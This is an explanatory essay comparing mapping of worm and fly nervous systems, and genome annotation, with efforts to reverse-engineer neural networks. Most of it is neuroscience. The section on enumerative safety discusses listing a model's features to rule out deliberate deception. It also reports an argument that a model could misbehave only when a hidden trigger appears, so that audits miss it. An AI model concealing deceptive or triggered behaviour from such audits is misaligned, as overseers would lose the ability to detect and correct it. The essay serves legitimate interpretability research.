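# Connectomics and genome annotation as precedents for mapping neural networks with machine help

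## What is being compared, and why

Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps nervous systems. Its maps, called connectomes, show the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses, which are the contacts where one neuron signals to another. Genome annotation is the corresponding work on DNA. It identifies genes and other stretches in a sequence of chemical letters and records what each of them does. In both fields, biologists came to study systems too large to chart by hand, and they passed more and more of the work to machines while still correcting the errors themselves. The best-known systems they have mapped are the worm and fly nervous systems and the human genome.

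Interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained neural network do. The networks behind current language models are also far too large to chart by hand, so the biologists' experience seems useful for estimating what it might cost to map one mostly by machine, and how much people would understand from the result. How useful it is depends on what the two kinds of map have in common.

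### Weights that anyone can read

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, and hardly at all on rules written by a programmer. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total. A common rule is to replace any negative total with zero. With that rule, a neuron with two inputs and the weights 1 and −1 outputs the amount by which the first input exceeds the second, or zero if it does not. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, each feeding the next. The first layer receives an image or a passage of text as a string of numbers, and the last produces a classification or a guess at the next word.

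An automatic training process sets a neural network's weights. It starts from random values, runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. A large model repeats this a great many times. People therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

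A trained network can be inspected in a way that no brain can. Anyone with the file of weights can read every weight exactly, run the network on any input, record the activity of every neuron, and repeat the run with one neuron switched off. But reading the weights explains almost nothing about how the network works. A single weight gives only the strength of one neuron's effect on another, and the significance of that effect depends on what the two neurons do, which depends on other weights. Recording the activity is not enough either, because there are too many possible patterns to examine. A hundred neurons would have 2<sup>100</sup> patterns, about 10<sup>30</sup>, even if each could only be on or off, and large language models have millions of neurons. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, cites this exponential growth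 as the reason to look for parts that people can reason about one at a time.

Testing a network from the outside does not remove the need to map its internals. Tests can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one, even if the capability never appears in a long run of tests. Barez and colleagues add that two models with identical outputs may compute them in quite different ways, one of which may break down on unfamiliar inputs.

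The most demanding aim in the field is complete reverse engineering. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe it as specifying a network's whole computation, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode, a program written for human readers. Barez and colleagues call the programme ambitious interpretability and list tests for it. A description of a feature should let a reader simulate it. A proposed circuit, a set of connected parts thought to carry out one task, should prove both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour when researchers interfere with it. They report that current tools fall far short of the coverage this would take. Some researchers have given up this aim. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described how his team at Google DeepMind turned from reverse engineering to work it could check on present models.

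### Features and superposition

Reverse engineering has to start from parts, and the obvious candidates are the neurons. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so characterising the neurons and their connections is not enough to understand a network. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers have therefore moved from neurons to features. A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's internal activity that they take to stand for one thing.

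Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across several neurons instead of its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks built for the purpose, one of which had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important; when each was rarely present, it represented more. The geometry can be drawn with two neurons as the axes of a graph and the five features as arrows of length 1 from the origin, spaced 72 degrees apart. A feature's reading is the distance that the network's current state lies along that feature's arrow. If only one feature is on, its reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81.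 Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the feature that is on. But if two features 144 degrees apart are on, each reads 0.19 and the absent feature between them reads 0.62, so the same procedure leaves only the absent feature. Such errors do little harm as long as features seldom occur together, so two neurons can represent five features.

The experimenters knew what the features in these toy models were because they had invented them. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can come to respond to unrelated things for other reasons. If the hypothesis is right, nothing in the weights file marks where one part ends and another begins. Researchers have to infer the parts from the network's activity. For example, they can train a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder,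 to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few features.

### Enumerative safety

Elhage and colleagues cared about this because they wanted a way to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive, and it was unclear how anyone could show that. The most promising path they saw was to list every feature in the model and check that none is dangerous, an approach called enumerative safety. A complete list would justify statements that begin with "all" or "none", which no sample of tests can do, and it might reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

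Elhage and colleagues set aside the simplest version of this idea, in which a researcher looks for a deception feature, finds none, and declares the model honest. A model that represents the world will also represent its unpleasant sides, and could hardly follow the plot of a spy novel without representing deception. They hoped to make the subtler claim that no feature related to deception takes part in certain specified circuits. Olah, one of the paper's authors, returned to the idea a year later and called it "vague, highly speculative".

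Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Labelling a feature "lying" doesn't show which of these it represents, and asking how dangerous a single feature is may be the wrong question. In a later review of the essay, Charbel-Raphaël added that a model might behave badly only when a hidden trigger appears. A list of features compiled from the model's activity on ordinary inputs would then omit the one that mattered. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it is serious because the list would look complete to the researchers who made it.

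There is also some doubt about whether the full list exists. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces the enumeration strategy to both *Toy Models of Superposition* and Olah's note. It argues that the strategy depends on a strong assumption, roughly that a network's computation can be reduced to its features, and that this assumption is probably untrue, though weaker forms of it probably hold.

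### Two lessons from biology

People who compare biology with interpretability usually draw one of two lessons. The hopeful one is that automation cuts labour by orders of magnitude, so a few laboratories can finish a project that no institution could otherwise staff. To take invented figures, suppose that a network has a million features and that a researcher needs half an hour to study and label each one. The job would take 500,000 hours, or 250 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. If a machine proposed the labels and a person spent eighteen seconds checking each one, it would take 2.5 person-years, a hundredth of the time. The saving could mislead, though, because eighteen seconds may be enough to catch an absurd label but far too little to catch one that is subtly wrong.

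Olah thinks that handing interpretability to AI systems may be the best way for it to keep up as models grow. He would still prefer methods that people can carry out themselves, partly because people would have to decide whether to trust an AI system that audits others. He also mentions a middle course, in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts. The biologists arrived at a similar division of labour, which is one reason to examine their costs in detail.

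The discouraging lesson is that a complete map of a system does not explain how the system works. The strongest version is that the great biological maps brought no understanding of function at all. A milder version is that a map helps but has to be combined with other evidence, such as recordings of activity or experiments that alter the system. For interpretability, the strong version implies that a complete list of features would be nearly worthless as a safety argument, while the milder one implies that the list would be worth making only alongside other kinds of evidence. Either version is compatible with the hopeful lesson, which is about how much effort a map takes to make rather than how useful it is.

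### Five stages, from raw data to explanation

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "mapping" for several kinds of work. It helps to separate five stages: reading the raw data, finding the parts, labelling them, predicting behaviour, and explaining it. A city and its traffic can illustrate all five.

Reading the raw data means recording the system in enough detail for the later stages. For the city, an aircraft photographs every block. Even flawless photographs are only coloured dots, with no streets identified yet. At this stage a biologist images slices of brain tissue or reads the letters of a stretch of DNA. An artificial network needs almost no work here, because its weights are already stored on a disk.

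Finding the parts means deciding which dots belong to which street, and where streets meet. One mistake at this stage can cause many others. A flyover looks like a crossroads from above, and a mapmaker who records it as one adds a turn that no driver can make, which makes every route that uses the turn false too. This stage produces a map, which is a record of a system's parts and connections, with or without labels.

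Annotating, or labelling, a mapped part means stating what it is or does. On a street map, the street names, the one-way arrows and the word "hospital" are all annotations. Some labels take much less work than others. Anyone can read "hospital" off a sign on the roof, but finding out which streets the ambulances rely on takes weeks of watching. A map with only the easy labels can look as finished as one with both kinds.

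Predicting behaviour means stating in advance what the system will do, for instance how many cars will be on the bridge at eight o'clock next Tuesday. A planner might work this out from the street map and a table of where people live and work. A student without a map could do about as well by counting cars on a few earlier Tuesdays. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence of understanding. This is even clearer with an artificial network, where running a copy of the weights on the same input normally predicts the original's output exactly but doesn't help anyone understand the network. A prediction counts in favour of a map only if somebody derived it from the map.

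An explanation describes how the parts produce a behaviour, well enough to predict what happens under new inputs and interventions. An intervention is a deliberate change to a part, made to see what follows. If the queue on the bridge forms because three roads merge into one lane in front of a traffic light with a short green phase, then a longer green phase should shorten the queue. A football match across the river should lengthen it, even if no match has ever fallen on a Tuesday. The student's counts support neither prediction. The street map shows the merging roads but not the timing of the light, so it supplies part of the explanation, and somebody still has to time the light at the junction.

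A project can complete one of these stages and barely begin the next, and speeding up one stage does not necessarily speed up another. For example, software can trace streets a thousand times faster than a draughtsman without making the work at the junction any faster.

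## The worm C. elegans: a complete wiring diagram since 1986

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. The hermaphrodite, its usual form, has exactly 302 neurons, and biologists can recognise the same neurons from one animal to the next. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues in Cambridge published the first wiring diagram of a whole nervous system, in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. Researchers have had this connectome longer than any other, so the worm is a good test of the claim that such maps bring no understanding of function.

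### Fifteen years of tracing

Brenner wanted to know how genes build a nervous system and how a nervous system produces behaviour, and he thought a complete wiring diagram was essential to answering both questions. Synapses are too small for a light microscope, and an electron microscope has a tiny field of view, so he chose C. elegans, which is small enough to photograph from end to end.

*The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes the method. Nichol Thomson, a technician, cut worms into long unbroken series of extremely thin slices and photographed them through a microscope. In each photograph, a neuron's fibre appears as a small outline among many others. To follow it, someone has to find the matching outline in each successive photograph, recording every synapse along the way. The group traced more than 8,000 slices, according to *Unraveling the mechanisms of synapse formation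 and axon regeneration*.

Brenner hoped to use a computer for this step, and in 1969 he hired White, a physics graduate who had taught himself electronics. The laboratory bought a Modular I, a room-sized machine that took its input from punched paper tape. Before the group could write any tracing software, they had to write an operating system, a text editor and a disk filing system. They then projected the photographs one by one onto an electronic tablet and traced the cell outlines, which the computer stacked into three-dimensional shapes. A person still decided which outline belonged to which cell. The system eventually ran, but never well enough, because a machine with 64 K of memory and a 22-megabyte disk was too small even for a worm's nervous system.

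So they did the job on paper. Eileen Southgate, another technician, made large prints of the photographs, and she and White marked each neuron with its own coloured number from print to print. They used fine drawing pens whose ink came off with alcohol. This let them erase one set of numbers when, as sometimes happened, two trails met at a branch point and turned out to be one neuron. This was an early form of proofreading, and the mistake it corrected, recording one cell as several, is now called a split error.

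No single series of slices covered a whole worm. Where two series overlapped, the cells and connections looked so similar that the group could match them and assemble a composite from several animals. The composite contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and about 600 gap junctions, which are channels that couple two neurons electrically. It also had about 2,000 neuromuscular junctions, where neurons act on muscles. The project took 15 calendar years from White's arrival, including time spent building the computer system, so the figure does not convert into person-years.

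The tracing was very accurate. Emmons reports that when biologists later made neurons glow in living worms and checked the paths of the fibres against the 1986 maps, they found a single tracing error.

### What the revisions changed

The list of connections needed more repair than the shapes of the neurons. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney, Chen and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) added or updated over 3,000 synaptic contacts. The old diagram lacked connection details for 58 motor neurons (neurons that drive muscles) in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Nobody had documented the dorsal side of the mid-body at all. The team recovered much of this from the Cambridge group's own micrographs and handwritten notes, and rephotographed some of the original slices. They also checked that each synapse recorded as sent from neuron A to neuron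 B was also recorded as received by B from A, and found mismatches affecting 561 synapses.

The version by Varshney and colleagues has 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 gap junctions and 1,410 neuromuscular junctions. These totals cover only 279 neurons and leave out the 20 in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, so they are not directly comparable with the 1986 totals. Varshney and colleagues estimate that the diagram is only about 90% complete. Gap junctions are hard to see in conventional micrographs, and the images cover some stretches of the body only sparsely.

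For *Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes* (2019), Cook, Jarrell and colleagues re-examined the old hermaphrodite prints, added new images of a male's head, and produced wiring diagrams of both sexes that run from the sense organs to the muscles. They too had no image series of one entire animal, so they combined several series and filled the remaining gaps by extrapolating from regions where the wiring repeats. This version also had errors. Another team rechecked it and found that it listed only one of more than 50 synapses onto a particular head muscle.

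In *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021) asked how far the wiring differs between individuals. They reconstructed the brains of eight genetically identical hermaphrodites, ranging in age from a newly hatched larva to two young adults. The number of chemical synapses in the brain grew from about 1,300 to about 8,000. About 43% of the connections (pairs of cells joined by at least one synapse) were not conserved from animal to animal. These variable connections held only 16% of the synapses because most were weak. In adults, they averaged 1.4 synapses each, compared with 6.6 for stable connections. The shared wiring is therefore just over half of the diagram when measured by connections, and most of it when measured by synapses. Identifying which connections are shared requires maps of more than one worm.

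The new maps took far less time than the first, but people still did most of the tracing. Once its software was ready, Emmons's laboratory took about two years to finish mapping the wiring of the male's tail, a job others had begun in the 1970s. People used the software to mark images with mouse clicks, but still traced the neurons themselves. Witvliet and colleagues automated some of the slicing and photography, and used software to fill out hand-traced skeletons into solid shapes. Correcting those shapes took at least 1,120 person-hours, or a little over half a person-year. That figure excludes the tracing and the marking of synapses, which three people marked independently in every brain. Automatic segmentation, in which software assigns every point of the images to a cell, became important with the fly's much larger brain.

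### The touch circuit, neuron by neuron

The worm's response to a light touch is the best evidence that the diagram is useful. A worm stroked with an eyebrow hair backs away if touched near the head and moves forward if touched near the tail. *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues, 1985) traced the pathways for these responses through six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons (neurons that link other neurons) and 69 motor neurons.

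The touch receptors have long fibres that run just beneath the worm's outer covering. The ALM pair serves the front of the body and the PLM pair the rear, according to the anatomical reference site WormAtlas. The other two receptors, AVM and PVM, are single cells. Researchers had already suspected that these neurons sense touch, because micrographs showed that they lie close to the surface and contain unusually large microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells.

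When the hair strokes the front of the worm, ALM and AVM respond. Their signal reaches the interneuron pair AVD, which activates the motor neurons for crawling backwards. A second pathway for front touch runs through another pair, AVB. When the hair strokes the rear, PLM responds, and its signal passes through the pair PVC to the motor neurons for crawling forwards. In both directions, another set of motor neurons provides cross-inhibition, which reinforces the bending wave that moves the worm.

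The researchers worked out this scheme from the anatomy, then tested it by killing chosen cells with a laser. Worms without the touch receptors no longer reacted to the hair, and killing the interneurons confirmed which of them served forward movement and which served backward movement. A mutation in the gene *unc-4* provided an unplanned test. Worms with this mutation swim forward normally, but when touched on the head they curl up instead of reversing. White found that their backward motor neurons on the belly side received connections from the forward interneurons and lacked those from the backward ones, which is the kind of fault we would expect from the scheme.

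This is a real explanation because it lets us predict what happens when somebody interferes with a part. It also relied on evidence from outside the diagram. Worm neurons were too small for electrodes at the time, so some of the evidence that the motor neurons drive the muscles came from *Ascaris*, a pig parasite that is a hundred times longer and has corresponding neurons. Later experiments on a related reflex, withdrawal from a tap, generally confirmed the roles of the cells, but they showed no role for one of the interneuron pairs and implicated two cells outside the original circuit.

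### Where the wiring became unreadable

Most other behaviour depends on neurons in the head, and there the same approach failed. Emmons describes these neurons as so heavily cross-connected that each has a path to nearly any other in a few steps. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) reports about 2,300 synaptic connections in the worm, or nearly eight for each neuron. As a rough calculation, if each neuron sends signals to eight others, two steps can reach up to 64 neurons and three steps up to 512, which is more than the worm has. In practice many paths overlap, but almost every pair of sensory neuron and muscle is still connected by some path, so finding one does little to explain behaviour.

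The worm's behaviour is also less predictable than a reflex. A worm searching for food alternates between runs and turns, and it turns more often when conditions get worse. An observer can estimate the probability of a turn but not when it will happen. Nearly four decades after the first diagram, Emmons (2024) wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* that the circuits underlying behaviour were still incompletely described and that the functions of many neurons remained unknown.

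Electron micrographs show the direction of a chemical synapse but not its sign (whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron). Suppose that neuron A connects to B and C, and that C also connects to B. If all three connections are excitatory, activity in A raises activity in B by both routes. If the connection from C to B is inhibitory, the two routes have opposite effects on B, and the result depends on their strengths and timing. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases. In an artificial neural network, by contrast, the weights give the sign and strength of every connection.

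Biologists can guess whether a connection excites or inhibits from the genes that each neuron uses, but the guesses can be wrong. The neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with one transmitter, yet its overall effect on AIY is excitatory because it also releases a neuropeptide, a short protein fragment that acts as a signal. The number or size of the synapses is only a proxy for a connection's strength.

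Neuropeptides cause a further difficulty because many of them never pass through a synapse. They diffuse through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with a matching receptor, even one that the sender does not touch, so tracing fibres does not reveal these connections. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues mapped some of these signals, along with those of monoamines such as dopamine, in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2016).

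Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues inferred a much fuller draft of the peptide connections. They used laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors to select 92 pairings of a peptide gene with a receptor gene. They then looked up which neurons use those genes, and counted a connection wherever one neuron makes the peptide, another has the receptor, and the two are close enough together. Even with a strict limit on distance, the network contained 34% of all possible connections, compared with 2.5% for the synaptic wiring. The CAN neurons, which have no chemical synapses, have many of these inferred peptide connections.

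In total, 1,522 pairs of neurons have both a synaptic and a peptide connection. They account for only about 5% of the peptide connections but, on the figures above, roughly two-thirds of the synaptic ones, so neurons that are wired together often also have a peptide connection that the diagram omits. However, the peptide connections are only possible routes for signals. Nobody observed signals passing along them, and a neuron that can send a peptide to another may seldom do so.

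### Stimulating neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between the worm's neurons. They bred worms whose neurons carried one protein that made them respond to light and another whose glow tracked their activity. With the worm held still, they aimed a brief pulse of light at one neuron, watched the others for 30 seconds, and moved on to the next. In 113 worms they covered 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, or 66% of all such pairs in the head.

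Under a deliberately strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs, or 6%, counted as functionally connected, which means that stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The signal could take any route, including through other neurons. Directly wired pairs were more likely to pass the test than pairs several steps apart. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs counted as functionally *non*-connected, which required consistent evidence of no response.

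A synapse count describes only the direct connection between two neurons, so the researchers also built a computer model of the whole network. They took its connection strengths from the wiring and its signs from gene activity, then compared its predicted responses with the measured ones. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured responses. Over all pairs, though, the model fit the data worse than guessing the average response every time. The researchers then fitted the signs and strengths to the data, allowing only connections present in the diagram. The fit improved but remained poor. This second result is more damaging to the diagram because missing signs and strengths cannot fully explain the poor fit.

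To see whether signals outside the synapses were responsible, the researchers repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides and monoamines normally. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still not well. Fifty-three pairs of neurons were functionally connected in normal worms and non-connected in the mutants, which makes them candidates for communication purely outside synapses. In a separate test, the neuron RID, which has few, weak outgoing synapses, evoked strong responses in three types of neuron that the anatomical model predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or vanished.

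The disagreement probably has other causes besides peptides. The model relied on simplified assumptions about how neurons behave, and responses varied between trials. The worms' genetic modifications also made them sluggish. Even when free to crawl, they averaged 0.02 millimetres a second after receiving the drug that switched on the light-sensitive protein, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Some connections may matter only when a worm is moving or hungry.

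Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts did badly, the anatomical model did somewhat better, and a simulation built from the measured responses did best. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, models a core group of the neurons that control forward and backward crawling. Its developers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the results with the measured atlas. With no stimulus, the forward neurons settled at a higher level of activity than the reversal neurons, a built-in bias towards moving forward. The model covers one well-studied part of the worm, where much of the earlier success with the wiring diagram also came.

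### Seung, Movshon and the people who used the map

The dispute over what the worm's connectome had achieved peaked before any of these measurements existed. On 2 April 2012, two neuroscientists debated at Columbia University whether the brain's wiring makes us who we are (Radiolab, 2012). Sebastian Seung, then at MIT, had written a popular book in favour of mapping connectomes, and Anthony Movshon of New York University opposed him.

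Seung argued that the field was short-sighted because scientists kept to narrow questions to get the next paper and the next grant. He thought a map of all the connections might reveal how a brain stores memories, or what has gone wrong in schizophrenia. Movshon replied that a wiring diagram is at the wrong scale. According to Hutton's *Brain Brawl*, Movshon wanted to understand what the brains of different individuals have in common, which a map of every synapse in one brain would not show. He also did not see how anyone would get from the connections to the computation they carry out. The two disagreed less than the billing suggested. Seung hoped to map a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in his lifetime, and NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012), a blogger's account of the webcast, noted that he had pulled back from his larger claims.

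Movshon used the worm as evidence. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, published later that year, quotes him as saying that the connectome had not "materially enhanced" understanding of the worm and that "by itself" it "has not explained anything". The people who worked with the diagram mainly disputed the first claim. Chalfie called the diagram "absolutely critical" to his work on the touch circuit, because without it he would not have known which cells were connected. Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University said her group consulted the diagrams for hypotheses in every experiment. X. Z. Shawn Xu of the University of Michigan, whose work had identified four neurons that respond to light in this soil-dwelling worm, thought nearly every study of the worm's behaviour had benefited from the diagram.

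Scientists who use a map have some reason to praise it, but the touch circuit is hard to reconcile with Movshon's first claim. His second is close to what many connectome researchers said themselves, that a connectome is necessary but not sufficient. It may not always be necessary, either. Bargmann and Marder point out in *From the connectome to brain function* that researchers studying several other invertebrates worked out the wiring by combining electrical recordings with neuron tracing, so their maps included activity from the start. One such system, the 30 neurons that control a crab's or lobster's stomach, also shows the limits of any fixed diagram, because certain chemicals can make a neuron leave one rhythmic circuit and join another.

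Movshon argued the case again in 2016, in a debate with Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute that the Cognitive Neuroscience Society reported. Helmstaedter held that the structure of neuronal circuits is the key to modelling the mind, while Movshon held that the key is functional models based on careful analysis of behaviour. Bargmann relied on the worm's diagram but raised a separate objection about cost. She told Scientific American in 2012 that she did not want a "Manhattan Project for the connectome". She said the human genome project was different because biologists already knew how to sequence DNA when they began it, whereas they were not yet good enough at reading connectomes.

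## The fruit fly: making the map

When Bargmann said in 2012 that biologists were not yet good enough at reading connectomes, nobody had mapped the whole brain of an adult insect. Since 2020 biologists have published four large maps of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. The fly has about 140,000 neurons in its brain and another 20,000 in its ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. That is more than 500 times as many as the worm has, and far too many to trace with coloured pens.

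*A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020) described the hemibrain, a block of one female's brain containing about 25,000 neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) covered the entire brain of another female, with 139,255 neurons, for the FlyWire project. Two maps of both brain and nerve cord were published in 2026. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, in *Nature*, described a female. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, published in *Cell* in September, described a male. Berg, Beckett and colleagues had released the male map in a 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. The male map has about 166,700 neurons, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous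 system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that produced the worm diagram.

### From tissue to images

The thinnest fibres in a fly's brain are usually about 50 nanometres across and can be as narrow as 15, so the images have to be extremely fine. The hemibrain team stained a brain with heavy metals, set it in epoxy and cut it into slabs 20 micrometres thick with a heated, oiled diamond knife. Each cut destroyed only about 30 nanometres of tissue, little enough to follow a fibre from one slab to the next. In the microscope, an ion beam shaved away the face of each slab layer by layer, and an electron beam imaged each new surface. Thirteen slabs yielded 26 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres on a side. The male map needed 160 trillion, which took seven such microscopes 13 months to image.

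The other two maps came from physical slices, about 40 nanometres thick, photographed one at a time. For the female brain and nerve cord, a partly automated system collected 7,010 slices on a tape that passes through the microscope. FlyWire used only existing images of a whole fly brain, which another group had released in 2018. Slicing is faster and cheaper than using the ion beam, but it gives coarser detail in depth and more damaged images.

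Next, software aligns the images. If two neighbouring slices are misaligned by more than a fibre's width, the fibre appears to continue into the wrong cell. Slabs also warp when they go into fresh plastic, so the hemibrain team had to flatten each one digitally before joining it to the next. In the male fly, the brain and nerve cord met at the neck at an angle of about 25 degrees. The software bent the images only near the join, because people had already begun correcting cells in the brain.

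### Splits and merges

Segmentation assigns every voxel to a cell. Flood-filling networks did this for the hemibrain and the male map. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes these networks as starting from one pixel and identifying all the others that belong to the same object. The paint-bucket tool in a drawing program works similarly, but it stops wherever the colour changes. A flood-filling network is trained on examples of correctly outlined cells, so it can ignore a dark speck inside a cell and stop at a faint membrane. It marks the voxels in a small window that seem to belong to the cell, moves the window towards the edge of the marked region, and repeats until there is nothing left to add.

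The hemibrain networks were trained on about five billion labelled voxels from two of the slabs. They did badly on other slabs, where the images looked slightly different, until the team used another kind of network to make all the slabs look similar. FlyWire used an older method that needs less computing power, in which a network marks the likely boundaries between cells and software then groups the enclosed pieces.

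Both methods make two kinds of mistake. A split error cuts one neuron into several pieces, which hides connections because the synapses on a detached piece no longer belong to any known cell. A merge error joins several neurons into one, which creates false connections. In FlyWire, the median neuron within the brain receives connections from 11 others and sends connections to 13, counting only connections with at least five synapses. It therefore lies on 11 × 13 = 143 two-step routes, and two such neurons with no partners in common lie on 286. If the software merges them, the combined cell appears to have 22 inputs and 26 outputs, which gives 572 routes, half of them false.

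Reducing false splits tends to increase false merges, and vice versa. The first pass over the hemibrain produced small, reliable pieces. A person could expect to follow a neuron for 163 micrometres before meeting an error, and only 0.25% of the total fibre length lay in pieces containing a false merge. Software then joined pieces that seemed to belong together, which raised the expected run to 585 micrometres but also raised the share of length in pieces containing a false merge to 27.6%. Earlier teams had avoided false merges because they were hard to undo. Scheffer and colleagues accepted them because new software let a proofreader mark a few points that belonged to different cells and see the merged shape split.

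Even a low error rate leaves mistakes in most long neurons. Suppose that software makes one error per 1,000 micrometres on average, at random places. Its chance of tracing a whole neuron correctly is then about 0.999 raised to the power of the neuron's length in micrometres. FlyWire's neurons average 690 micrometres in the optic lobes, the parts of the brain that process vision, and 2,130 in the central brain. At those average lengths, about half of the optic lobe neurons would have no errors, compared with 12% of the central-brain neurons. The neurons that carry signals from the central brain back to the optic lobes average 4,920 micrometres, and fewer than 1% of neurons that long would have no errors. To get nine in ten average-length central-brain neurons right, the software could make only one error in about 20,000 micrometres.

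### Finding the synapses

At a typical fly synapse, one release site faces several receiving fibres. The hemibrain contains about 9.5 million release sites and 64 million receiving sites. Scheffer and colleagues estimated that one person could check 1,000 connections a day, so checking them all would take more than 230 working years. They trained neural networks to find the synapses instead. People labelled every synapse in small sample blocks from many brain regions. The team looked for regions where the networks missed too many synapses and trained an additional network on those regions.

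The male map scored about 0.82 on precision, the proportion of detected synapses that are real, and about 0.81 on recall, the proportion of real synapses that the software detects. Trained people working on the hemibrain typically reached about 0.8 on both for receiving sites, so by these measures the software is roughly as good as they are.

The worm diagram didn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, and the hemibrain's images gave no obvious clue either. Other neural networks can now predict which transmitter a neuron releases from the appearance of its release sites, after training on neurons whose transmitter is known from experiments. The three later maps all include these predictions. FlyWire's users generally assume that acetylcholine excites and that GABA and glutamate inhibit, which gives every connection a probable sign. Gap junctions are hard to see, as they were in the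 worm, and both the hemibrain and FlyWire leave them out.

### Proofreading

In the male project, 29 proofreaders corrected the segmentation over three years. Recruits trained for at least six weeks on a separate copy of the data. The team first attached stray cell bodies to their fibres and then looked for large false merges, which a person can often spot because the shape looks wrong for a neuron. After fixing most of those, they joined the big pieces into recognisable cells.

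The remaining work was on smaller fragments. The software proposed joins for some of them, and a proofreader accepted or rejected each one. When the software proposed none, the proofreader followed the fragment until it met a known neuron. Finally, people examined whole neurons, often comparing them with the matching neurons from the other side of the body, which made missing branches easier to spot.

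FlyWire opened to fly researchers soon after it began in 2019, and hundreds of people from more than 50 laboratories eventually took part. In the early years, researchers mostly corrected the tracings of neurons they wanted to study. Professional teams later made most of the remaining corrections, with help from volunteers who had played Eyewire, an online game about tracing neurons.

To check the result, Dorkenwald and colleagues proofread 826 neurons from the central brain again. The old and new versions scored 99.2% on a standard measure of agreement by volume. This is reassuring about the main branches, but much less so about the thin side branches, or twigs, which carry most of the receiving synapses despite taking up little volume.

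### Labels from earlier maps

The last step is cell typing, which sorts neurons into groups with similar shapes and connections. Most types recur in every fly, so once a type is defined in one map, researchers can look for it in the next. The hemibrain team had to name most of its neurons for the first time. FlyWire started from the hemibrain's types, and the 2026 teams could draw on both, as well as on separate maps of the nerve cord.

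Berg and colleagues first compared neurons by shape, warping the brains into a common space and using a program called NBLAST to score how closely each pair matched. Large, distinctive neurons were easy to pair this way, but many others looked too much alike. For those, the team compared connections to types it had already matched. Suppose a new neuron makes 30 synapses onto type X and 10 onto type Y. A candidate in an older map with 15 and 5 has the same proportions, so it scores a perfect 1. A candidate with 5 and 15 scores only 0.6. Each confirmed match added another type to compare by, so the team ran the procedure repeatedly, with people reviewing the results.

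In the male map, 97.5% of neurons matched a type in at least one earlier map. The female brain-and-cord team linked 147,846 neurons to existing labels, some by manual review and others by an algorithm alone. The labels also seem to be becoming more stable. Earlier researchers who matched the hemibrain to FlyWire had to revise over 44% of its cell types, whereas Berg and colleagues revised the labels of about 4% of FlyWire's neurons. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the first figure is a percentage of types and the second is a percentage of neurons.

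Copying labels saves a lot of work, but it makes the maps less independent. An early mistake can pass into every later map. When teams match neurons partly by their connections, similar connections between matched neurons are also less surprising. A label only marks a neuron as the same kind as one in another fly, so if nobody has studied that kind, its function is still unknown.

### What "complete" means

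All three recent maps are presented as complete in some sense. Dorkenwald and colleagues reserve the word "connectome" for a wiring diagram of a whole nervous system, or at least a whole brain. The hemibrain doesn't meet that standard, and they concede that a strict reader might exclude FlyWire too, since it has no nerve cord. The brain-and-cord maps meet it, with some gaps. The female map lacks the outermost layer of the visual system, and with it about 9,400 neurons.

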